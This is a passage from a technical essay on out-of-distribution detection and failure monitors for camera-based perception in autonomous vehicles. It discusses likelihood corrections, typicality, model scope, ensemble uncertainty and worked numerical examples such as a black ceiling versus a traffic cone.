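| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
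| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Other objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works best where the foreign images are much simpler than the training images. It does little for CIFAR-100, whose photographs have the same style and size as CIFAR-10's but show different things. Even the 0.736 for Glow is too favorable, because Serrà and colleagues compared the foreign images with the training images. New photographs from CIFAR-10 itself reach 0.618 in that comparison, but a monitor on the road has to accept new images of familiar kinds.

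In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues trained the second model instead of using a compressor. They assume that each image consists of a background part and a semantic part, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p · p(semantic). For the background model, they randomly changed some of the pixels in the training images, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the shapes of objects but leaves general statistics, such as the share of black pixels, mostly intact. The score is

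LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model, and a low value means that the image is probably foreign. If both models describe the background equally well, the background terms cancel and only the semantic part remains.

On images of clothing and handwritten digits, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. The digits had scored as familiar largely because they have more black background, and the share of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931. It rose only from 0.626 to 0.755 in a test on bacterial DNA, which was more realistic because the foreign classes were bacteria discovered after a cut-off year.

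Ren and colleagues used foreign data to choose the amount of noise and other settings, though not the foreign data they tested on. For CIFAR-10, they used greyscale versions of its own images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods which train an additional network on perturbed images fail on certain foreign datasets. The split is also doubtful for driving images, because the texture of the road surface would probably count as background, but a sheet of ice is mainly a change of texture.

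### Probable images and typical images

A different repair keeps a single model but also rejects images whose likelihood is too high, because samples from a high-dimensional distribution can lie far from its point of highest density. For example, a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, but almost all its samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away. The density there is lower by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶, but the region around that distance has so much more volume that it contains nearly all the probability. This region, called the typical set, consists of the points whose NLL is close to the distribution's average NLL, or entropy H.

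Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers are like points near the origin, with a high density but outside the typical set. In support, they point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. Their test takes a batch of M images and rejects it if

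| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

They estimate H as the average NLL of the training images and set ε by resampling batches from familiar images kept out of training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the training average was 3.386 bits per dimension. The average for a large batch of new CIFAR-10 photographs would differ from this by about 0.08, and the average for a large batch of house numbers by about 1.00, so the test separates the two easily.

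A car has to judge one image at a time, and the NLLs of single images vary much more than the averages of large batches. Averaging over consecutive video images removes little of this variation because the images are nearly identical. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) argues that a model fitted by maximum likelihood is generally a poor detector for single images, because training does not account for how widely the log-likelihoods of familiar images spread. The wider the spread, the more easily a foreign image's log-likelihood can fall within it. A later section describes a robot car whose NLLs for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

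Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss foreign images whose typical set lies inside the model's own. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shows that such cases are easy to construct. One method is to convert a foreign image into its list of numbers z, then rescale z to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The rescaled z lies in the typical set of the normal distribution. One can also make the likelihoods of foreign images match those of familiar ones for almost all the pairs of datasets studied, without knowing the model's parameters.

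Which property should define a typical point is also open to dispute. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), returns to the normal distribution and compares judging a point by its length with judging it by the average of its coordinates. The origin looks highly atypical by length, which is 0 instead of about 55, but normal by average, because a typical sample's coordinates also average close to 0. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has exactly the typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the usual value.

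### A badly fitted model or a thin region

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the typicality explanation. They question whether the foreign images people care about lie where the true training distribution has high density. If CIFAR-10 photographs never look like house numbers, their true distribution has almost no density at images of house numbers, and the high likelihood the model assigns to those images is an estimation error. On this view, the typicality test compensates for a badly fitted model.

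Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. A universal guarantee is impossible because, whatever set of images a detector accepts, some foreign distribution produces only images from that set. Each repair in this section therefore depends on an assumption about the foreign images. The complexity score works only if a general compressor handles them well relative to the trained model, the likelihood ratio only if their semantic part sets them apart, and the typicality test only if their average likelihood is unusual.

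*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) agrees with Zhang and colleagues that familiar and foreign images need not overlap, but disputes that a poor fit causes the misjudgment. Its evidence is that the likelihood also fails to separate foreign images from images the model generated. Generated images follow the model's distribution by construction, so a poor fit to the training data cannot explain that failure.

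The alternative explanation relies on the difference between density and probability. A region with a density of 1,000 and a volume of one billionth has a probability of only one millionth, so a model can assign a very high density there and still almost never generate an image from it. Simple images occupy such thin regions because they can vary in fewer ways. The proposed fix estimates an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the image can change while remaining plausible under the model. The method flags an image as foreign if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low.

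### Density changes with the coordinates

Even a model that fits perfectly can misjudge which images are foreign, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how we choose to represent the data.

Judging novelty by density can give different results depending on how a pixel's brightness is stored. Suppose the brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and no brightness is more novel than another. Cameras often store a compressed version of brightness, and a simple one is u = √x, which has density 2u. A dark pixel with x = 0.04 is stored as 0.2 and has a density of 0.4, whereas a bright pixel with x = 0.81 is stored as 0.9 and has a density of 1.8. The dark pixel now counts as more novel, although nothing about the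 scene or its probabilities has changed. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection by density relies on strong hidden assumptions, which engineers ought to state.

What a monitor needs is the probability that an image is foreign. If a share π of all images are foreign, Bayes' rule gives the odds as

P(OOD | x) / P(familiar | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the training distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies p(x | OOD) and p(x) by the same factor, 2u in the pixel example, so their ratio stays the same. As Li and colleagues point out, knowing p(x) alone generally tells us nothing about the ratio.

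They illustrate this with one-dimensional data, where the training data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data come from N(2, 1). The training density is 0.054 at both 2 and −2, so the NLL rates these points as equally novel. The ratio works out to

p(x | OOD) / p(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If half of all inputs are foreign, a point at 2 is foreign with a probability of 88% and a point at −2 with a probability of 0.25%. If only one input in a hundred is foreign, the probability at 2 falls to 7%.

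Now suppose we use the NLL under a model N(μ, 1) and can choose μ freely. The best fit to the training data is μ = 0, but Li and colleagues show that detection is best as μ goes to −∞. The NLL is then lower for points further to the left, so it ranks the points in the same order as the ratio. A value of −3 is already almost as good. The following AUROCs can be calculated exactly, and the second column is for foreign data that lie on the other side:

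| Score | Foreign data from N(2, 1) | Foreign data from N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL under the correct model, N(0, 1) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| NLL under a badly fitted model, N(−3, 1) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Ratio calculated for N(2, 1) | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The badly fitted model is better only if the foreign data come from the side that suits it. The example shows that better fit and better detection are different goals, but not that engineers should want bad models. The correct density is a reasonable hedge when they don't know which side the foreign data will come from.

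### Better models that detect worse

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real images. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, with one normal distribution for each class, to the features that the image classifier ResNet-50 computes for ImageNet photographs. The fitted covariance matrix describes how the features vary together within a class. They then replaced it step by step with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to ImageNet worsened with every step, yet the AUROC for detecting photographs of other kinds of object rose. This matters for driving because the Mahalanobis distance, which Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues used to recognise bad weather, comes from a Gaussian model with a fitted covariance.

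They also compared how well normalizing flows of different sizes, trained on faces, could detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The flows with the worst likelihoods detected them poorly. Better likelihoods improved detection at first, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a larger generative model will make a better monitor.

The last experiment used a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. Its novelty score was the diffusion loss, a denoising error that approximates a bound on the NLL. The score failed on close-up photographs of textures, such as stripes, but did reasonably well on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. Li and colleagues found that the model often reconstructed the textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on that collection. An autoencoder fails in the same way when it reconstructs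 unfamiliar images too well.

The likelihood can mislead partly because it reflects distinctions that a user may not care about. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the model learns how common each breed is, any dog will look about 100 times more foreign than any cat, even though the user only wants to detect other animals and objects. Li and colleagues suggest modelling a coarser description of the image that keeps only what separates familiar from foreign, but concede that it may be hard to specify.

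### Repairs for diffusion models and flows

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihood bound of diffusion models too, especially the parts from low noise levels. The paper corrects for this by scoring images with a likelihood ratio instead, and reports results comparable to the best generative methods of the time.

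*SCOPED* (2025) applies typicality to single images with a diffusion model. It uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density, and the curvature, which is the sum of the log density's second derivatives. The standard normal distribution in d dimensions shows why these two quantities can reveal typicality. At a point x, the squared length of the score is ‖x‖² and the curvature is −d. The two have equal size exactly when ‖x‖ = √d, which is where typical samples lie.

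*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses continuous normalizing flows, which gradually transform an image into noise along a fixed, reversible path. The noise values for a familiar image should look like independent draws from a known distribution, and a statistical test checks whether they do. The test can work on a single image because each image provides thousands of values. It can also catch images that a test of the noise vector's length would miss. For example, a vector of 3,072 ones has the right length for a normal sample, but its identical values don't look like independent draws.

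The proof by Zhang and colleagues still applies to all of these repairs, since some foreign images could have a typical gradient and curvature or produce noise that passes the test. How often that happens on the road has to be measured. Tests on pairs of collections as different as animals and house numbers are a poor guide, because an image of a road with an unfamiliar obstacle shares most of its pixels with an image of an ordinary road.

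### When the kind of shift is known in advance

The best reply to these objections is that engineers often know much of what will go wrong. Fog, darkness, glare and dirty lenses are foreseeable, and a manufacturer can record or simulate them. It can then estimate the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) directly, without a generative model. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of ordinary and foggy images and gives a new image a well-calibrated probability c of being foggy, then c / (1 − c) estimates the ratio. The proof by Zhang and colleagues does not rule this out, because the engineers have specified the foreign distribution.

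Knowing how the foreign images are likely to differ from the training images can also improve a generative score. If they are likely to be much simpler, subtracting the compressed file size is a sensible correction. Ren and colleagues needed only grey versions of the training photographs to find settings that worked on house numbers. An engineer who has recordings of fog can check whether an ordinary reconstruction error rises in fog. If it does, the theoretical objections to likelihood matter little for detecting fog.

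This reply covers only the shifts that someone thought of. Li and colleagues cite autonomous driving as a case where foreign inputs are certain to occur but differ each time, and they found that a classifier with an extra class for foreign images worked only when the foreign images in training resembled those in the test. A manufacturer could run a trained detector for fog and glare alongside a general novelty score for everything else. It could measure the detector's error rates before the car goes on sale. For the general score, it could measure how often familiar images cause false alarms, but it would know the rate of missed obstacles only for those in the test set.

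## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The second premise was that a perception model's output is probably wrong on images unlike its training images. If this is false, even a perfect novelty score is a poor reason to fall back, because the car would keep rejecting correct outputs. Whether the premise holds depends on the perception model as well as the image.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. If f(x) is the model's output for an image x, Ω(x) is the correct output and X is the set of all possible images, the scope is

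D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor would accept every image in D_f and reject all others. A different network has a different scope, even if it learned from the same data, so it needs its own monitor. A predicted steering angle is never exactly right, so for such outputs an engineer would replace the equality with a tolerance, such as an error of at most two degrees.

An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the output can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations:

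| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | The network detects a pedestrian on a sunny pavement | The network misses a pedestrian half behind a parked car in the same sunny street |
| Unfamiliar image | A network trained on sunny days detects a pedestrian in light snow | The network marks the white roof of an overturned lorry as free space |

A perfect OOD detector accepts the top row and rejects the bottom row, while a perfect model-scope monitor accepts the left column and rejects the right. Unlike the monitor, the OOD detector rejects the pedestrian in the snow, which interrupts autonomous driving unnecessarily, and accepts the pedestrian behind the parked car, which lets a dangerous error through.

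Whether a new kind of object takes an image out of a model's scope depends on what the model has to output. A classifier with a fixed list of classes always misclassifies an object from a new class. A network that marks free space, however, can handle a traffic cone correctly without any cones in its training data, since it only has to mark that patch of ground as blocked.

### Where the training distribution ends

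Unlike the training distribution, the model's scope has a sharp boundary, at least when the correct outputs are known. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a ResNet-34 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When they brightened the test photographs by increasing amounts, its accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.804, 0.552 and then 0.379.

It is not obvious which of these brightness levels should count as out of distribution. At a factor of 2, the photographs look different from the training images, but the classifier still labels four out of five correctly. Suppose an engineer picks one level, and a detector perfectly separates photographs brightened to that level from an equal number of originals. The classifier's accuracies on the two sets determine how well this detector would find errors. In the table, recall is the share of all misclassified images that the detector rejects, and precision is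 the share of rejected images that the classifier got wrong.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Recall of a perfect OOD detector | Precision of a perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.804 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.552 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.379 | 91% | 62% |

If "probably wrong" means wrong more than half the time, the second premise holds only at a factor of 4. At a factor of 2, four out of five rejections are unnecessary. The detector performs its own task perfectly in every row, so the differences come entirely from the classifier and the choice of shift.

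Asking people to decide which images are out of distribution does not solve the problem, because the images they find strange are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also cite research showing that a new test image is almost never a weighted average of training images. By that standard, only the training images are clearly in distribution. The least ambiguous definition they offer calls a set of images out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value. But this definition depends on the model, and it applies to whole sets, so it cannot classify a single camera image.

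### A perfect detector that misses errors

Guérin and colleagues then measured how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They paired each training dataset with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to cause errors. Testing two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, on all 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios.

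They knew which images were foreign, so they could simulate a perfect detector by rejecting exactly those. For new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios (median recall was below 0.93). Its recall was even lower for the other shifts. Its precision was 1 for new classes, where every output is wrong by definition, but it rejected many correct outputs on altered images.

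Even the result for new classes is too favorable, because it depends on how many of the test images come from new classes. If a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new class, a perfect OOD detector flags 94% of its errors (the recall) when half of all images are from new classes. When only one image in a hundred is, recall falls to 14%, because most errors are then on familiar images. A car that usually drives on ordinary roads is closer to the second case, though errors on unfamiliar objects may be more dangerous.

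The experiment also compared six real monitors. Four used the classifier's output scores, and two used the features it computes just before the output. One of those two, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It clearly had the highest recall of the six at finding errors, but it had no clear advantage at finding foreign images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pass over the one that catches the most errors.

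Unlike an OOD detector, a model-scope monitor should also learn only from training images that the model classifies correctly. ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These belong to the training distribution but lie outside the model's scope, and their unusual features enlarge the boxes that Outside-the-Box fits to the training data. When Guérin and colleagues left out such images, the monitor's average recall across the 54 scenarios rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision almost unchanged at 0.68.

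All of these tests used small-image classification, and none used driving data. They show that a method's performance at OOD detection can differ from its performance at error detection, but measuring that gap for a car's perception requires tests on the road or in a simulator.

### The model's own uncertainty

An error monitor could use the perception model's uncertainty instead of a separate novelty score. Researchers divide this uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, an image of a pedestrian waiting at the kerb does not determine whether the pedestrian will step out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, which leave several sets of weights plausible.

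To separate the two, let q be a distribution over the plausible weights θ. For an image x and an output y with a fixed list of possible values, the following equation holds:

H(E_q[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_q[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The left side is the total predictive uncertainty, calculated after averaging the predictions of all plausible networks. On the right, the first term is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which is the aleatoric part. The second term, the mutual information between the output and the weights, is the epistemic part. It is zero when all networks give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more.

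Suppose four networks each give a probability that the car is about to collide:

| Collision probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first row could be the pedestrian at the kerb, and the second an object for which the training data do not determine the answer. Both have an average collision probability of 0.5, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. The third row could be an empty road or an obstacle that all four networks miss.

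For a numerical output such as a steering angle, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. If each network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², the total variance is E_q[σ²] + Var_q[μ], where the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic.

A large network has too many plausible sets of weights to list, so engineers work with a sample. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, and usually a different order of training examples. The trained networks have different weights, and the spread of their outputs estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

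Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network, so engineers don't have to train several. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 32 times, for example, they get 32 slightly different outputs, and the spread of those outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. The repeated runs take time while the car is driving.

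### Why uncertainty does not measure foreignness

Li and colleagues also argue that networks trained with labels are unsuited to detecting out-of-distribution images. A classifier learns only the features it needs to distinguish its training classes. Its uncertainty is about which of those classes fits the image, and the distance between the image's features and the training features shows only whether the image has unusual values for the features the classifier learned. Neither measures the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

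Feature-based detection can fail because the features leave out what makes an image unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance between features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks trained on ImageNet had the same problem to a lesser degree. Even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs could not separate the two sets completely.

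Irrelevant features may also obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular foreign set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one foreign set worsened detection of others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing what the foreign images will be.

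Networks can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that could each be the right label, so networks are uncertain about them even though the photographs are familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar photographs of striped textures as about familiar images. With the usual uncertainty scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

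Restricting the signal to epistemic uncertainty does not solve this. With unlimited training data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so the epistemic uncertainty would disappear even though foreign images would still exist. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted a final layer with a distribution over its weights, using increasing amounts of data on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the data grew, the model got worse at detecting foreign images, until it performed close to a single network with fixed weights. This is a problem for car manufacturers because they collect as much data as they can.

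### The same signals as error detectors

These results are strong evidence against using uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, but a car needs a way to detect when its perception is wrong, and some of these failures are useful for that purpose. A classifier that must choose one label for a photograph of a bicycle and a bench may well choose the wrong one, so high uncertainty is a useful warning. If a network recognises a pedestrian in light snow, low uncertainty prevents a needless fallback.

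Li and colleagues also point out that engineers design and train networks to keep their predictions the same under covariate shifts, when only the appearance of a scene changes. The better this works, the harder it is to tell from the predictions that the appearance has changed, which is the right behavior for an error detector. Forcing the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can even be harmful. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on a set of foreign images, detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy on images with covariate shifts fell by more than 10 percentage points.

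The objection still applies when a network is confident and wrong about something new. A striped texture doesn't belong to any of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a network that confidently assigns it to one makes an error that its uncertainty doesn't reveal. The result on growing datasets also matters for error detection, because a mostly hidden pedestrian may remain hard to detect with any amount of training data, and plausible networks may all give the same intermediate probability. An engineer who monitored only the epistemic uncertainty, rather than the total, would miss this case.

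### When every member of an ensemble is wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks misses an obstacle in 2% of images. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same obstacle in about three images per billion. If they always failed together, all five would miss it in 2% of images, and they would not disagree. Members of an ensemble usually share their training data and architecture, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the shared data contain no overturned lorries, none of the networks will have been trained on one.

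*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace slow engineering simulations, explains that in any ensemble, members that learn highly correlated solutions give a narrow range of uncertainty even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. An ensemble does not explicitly compare inputs with the training data, so engineers have to test whether its members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

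*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines one way to test this, the "average wrong agreement", which is the share of comparisons in which two ensemble members give the same wrong answer. In its example, five members classify three images, which gives ten pairs of members and 30 comparisons. Both members give the same wrong answer in 12 of these, so the measure is 0.4. In another 7, both are wrong but give different answers, and a monitor can use that disagreement.

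*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) tries to find shared errors before deployment. It starts from inputs on which all ensemble members agree and uses formal verification to search for small changes that make two members wrong at once. A member that often fails together with the others is a candidate for replacement. This can make an ensemble more diverse, but the search covers only small changes to known images, so it does not test the ensemble on unfamiliar scenes such as a street with an overturned lorry.

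In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note that an image may meet an aircraft landing system's intended operating conditions and cause no disagreement in an ensemble, while the network still fails to find the features it needs. Their monitor therefore checks the network's internal features, most of which concern the runway rather than the style of the image. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, but on an artificial dataset.

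### Uncertainty against reconstruction error in a driving simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles and dropout with two other monitors on recordings from the same Udacity simulator. One was SelfOracle, the autoencoder-based monitor described earlier. The other was ThirdEye, which checks for unusual patterns in attention maps. These maps show which image regions most influence the steering network, in this case DAVE-2. The monitors had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before the car left the road.

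The recordings contained 265 failures in three groups. The first group covers severe weather and darkness, and the second covers milder rain, fog and snow. In the third, the weather was sunny and familiar, but Grewal and colleagues used steering networks with deliberately introduced faults, such as inadequate training. SelfOracle's original test had no failures like those in the third group, which the driving conditions do not explain.

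The table gives recall and precision, averaged over the three warning times. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Severe weather: recall / precision | Milder weather: recall / precision | Faulty networks in sun: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
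| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

SelfOracle did well in severe weather, with higher precision than the five-member ensemble. When faulty networks drove in sunny weather, it missed far more failures than the other monitors. It caught 82% of these failures one second ahead, but only 49% at two seconds and 41% at three. A plausible explanation is that the images became unusual only after the car had drifted towards the edge of the road. In that case, a novelty score would detect a steering error only from its consequences.

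Several details weaken the ensembles' apparently clear win. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout settings and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each, but used only one previously chosen setting each for SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They also used the test recordings to pick the best threshold for every monitor, which nobody could do for a car before it goes on sale. Their account of false alarms is inconsistent, since they count them in normal sunny driving in one place and measure precision in the changed conditions in another.

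More importantly, the ensembles apparently did not include the faulty networks. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks, kept only those that could drive several laps safely, and measured their disagreement on recordings of other networks driving. In the third group, the ensemble therefore measured whether the steering outputs of competent networks agreed in the situations the faulty network got into, rather than the faulty network's own uncertainty. This may be a good monitor, but it supports checking a network against independent ones more than it supports relying on a network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

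Ensembles of these small networks took little time to run. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 13.6 for 32 dropout runs. A modern car's perception network is much larger, so running even five copies could require a lot of computation. The ensemble of 50 detected every failure in all three groups one second ahead, but three seconds ahead it detected 70% of those in milder weather.

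### Predicting missed people and bad plans

A monitor can also learn from examples of the perception model's errors, as Advani's monitors did. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) focus on missed people, an error that matters greatly for driving. They ran the object detector YOLOv8 on photographs of people and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts both sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers and learns to make the angle between them small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

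Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several monitors, each set to a 5% false alarm rate. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images their own monitor accepted. In the images accepted by three OOD detectors that used YOLOv8's features, it found 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly more than without a monitor. The AUROC for recognising unsafe images was 0.929 for their monitor and 0.525 to 0.543 for the OOD detectors. The photographs were familiar to YOLOv8, so its misses had little to do with novelty.

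The gap between the trained monitor and the best OOD detector narrowed on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, YOLOv8 found 66.1% of people with no monitor, 68.3% with the best OOD detector and 71.4% with the trained monitor. On sketches, it found more people with the best OOD detector (34.1%) than with the trained monitor (29.5%). Zimmermann and colleagues explain that in such extreme styles, a genuine shift tends to coincide with failure of the object detector. This supports a weak version of the second premise, that unfamiliarity predicts errors when the shift is large.

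The comparison on familiar photographs is uneven because the trained monitor learned from safe and unsafe examples, while the OOD detectors learned only from safe ones. With the same labels, a monitor that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%, and one that used both sets of features with an ordinary classifier instead of the angle reached 83.7%. So most of the gain comes from combining labels with both kinds of features, and little from the angle. Some of the gain may come from recognising crowds, since an image with twenty people is more likely to contain a missed person than an image with two. COCO is not driving data, and the monitor requires running a second large network.

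Results for driving itself are weaker. *Centaur* (2025) tested how well several measures of uncertainty could identify the images on which a path-planning network, Hydra-MDP, would fail. The best identified 62.8%. *Centaur* also adjusts the planner's weights during driving to reduce its uncertainty, but it reports a failure that this could not correct because the planner was confident in its original path. Advani's monitor of the planned path still performed well under many definitions of planning failure, including some that depend on road geometry it had no access to. A monitor may therefore learn which manoeuvres tend to go wrong without measuring novelty or uncertainty.

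### What each kind of monitor misses

Dario and colleagues compared an input monitor and a model-scope monitor on a network that finds the runway in synthetic images of aircraft landings. The input monitor rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was unusual relative to the training data. The model-scope monitor used boxes around the network's internal features, as Outside-the-Box does.

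The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images, counting any missed or false runway as an error. Each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, but the input monitor unnecessarily rejected 15.0% of all images, compared with 6.6% for the model-scope monitor. Of the images that the input monitor rejected, 21% had a wrong output, which is barely better than rejecting images at random, compared with 38% for the model-scope monitor.

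The input monitor became the better of the two when Dario and colleagues added strong random noise to the images. The network was now wrong on 81.6% of them, so the input monitor was right in most cases to reject every image, while the model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors. But the input monitor also rejected almost every image with light noise, and the network was still right on 68% of those. Neither monitor caught more than about a sixth of the errors under a moderate frosted blur, which evidently changed the four image properties too little.

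The model-scope monitor may have failed under noise because it checks only the features that belong to each runway the network has detected. If the network detects nothing, the monitor has nothing to check. A monitor of this design on a car would have the same gap whenever the network missed a pedestrian completely.

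## Visual changes that do not matter for driving

The third premise was that the perception model's error is about something that affects what the car should do. A pixel-based novelty score contains no information about this. It adds up differences over the whole image, so the weight of a change depends on its area and contrast.

### The ceiling and the cone in numbers

The small robot car of McAllister and colleagues has camera images of 64 by 36 pixels, or 2,304 pixels in all. For simplicity, treat them as greyscale, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An autoencoder trained in buildings with white ceilings will probably make a black ceiling too bright. Suppose the ceiling fills 30% of the image and the copy is off by 0.4 at each of its pixels. This adds

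0.30 × 0.4² = 0.048

to the mean squared error. A traffic cone that covers 20 pixels and is off by 0.8 adds

(20 / 2304) × 0.8² ≈ 0.0056

The harmless ceiling raises the score nearly nine times as much as the cone does. The ceiling would still raise it more if the cone were more conspicuous, because the cone would add only 0.0087 even with the largest possible error of 1 at every cone pixel.

If engineers raise the threshold until images of the black ceiling pass, a cone under a white ceiling has to cover about 173 pixels to add as much error as the black ceiling does. An object's area in the image is inversely proportional to the square of its distance, so a cone that covers 20 pixels from six metres away covers 173 from about two. The alarm would come after the car had driven two thirds of the way to the cone. Low contrast makes this worse because the error is squared. A grey cone on a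 grey floor, off by only 0.2, adds a sixteenth as much as the bright one. The fit term of a VAE is a rescaled squared error, so it ranks the ceiling and the cone in the same order.

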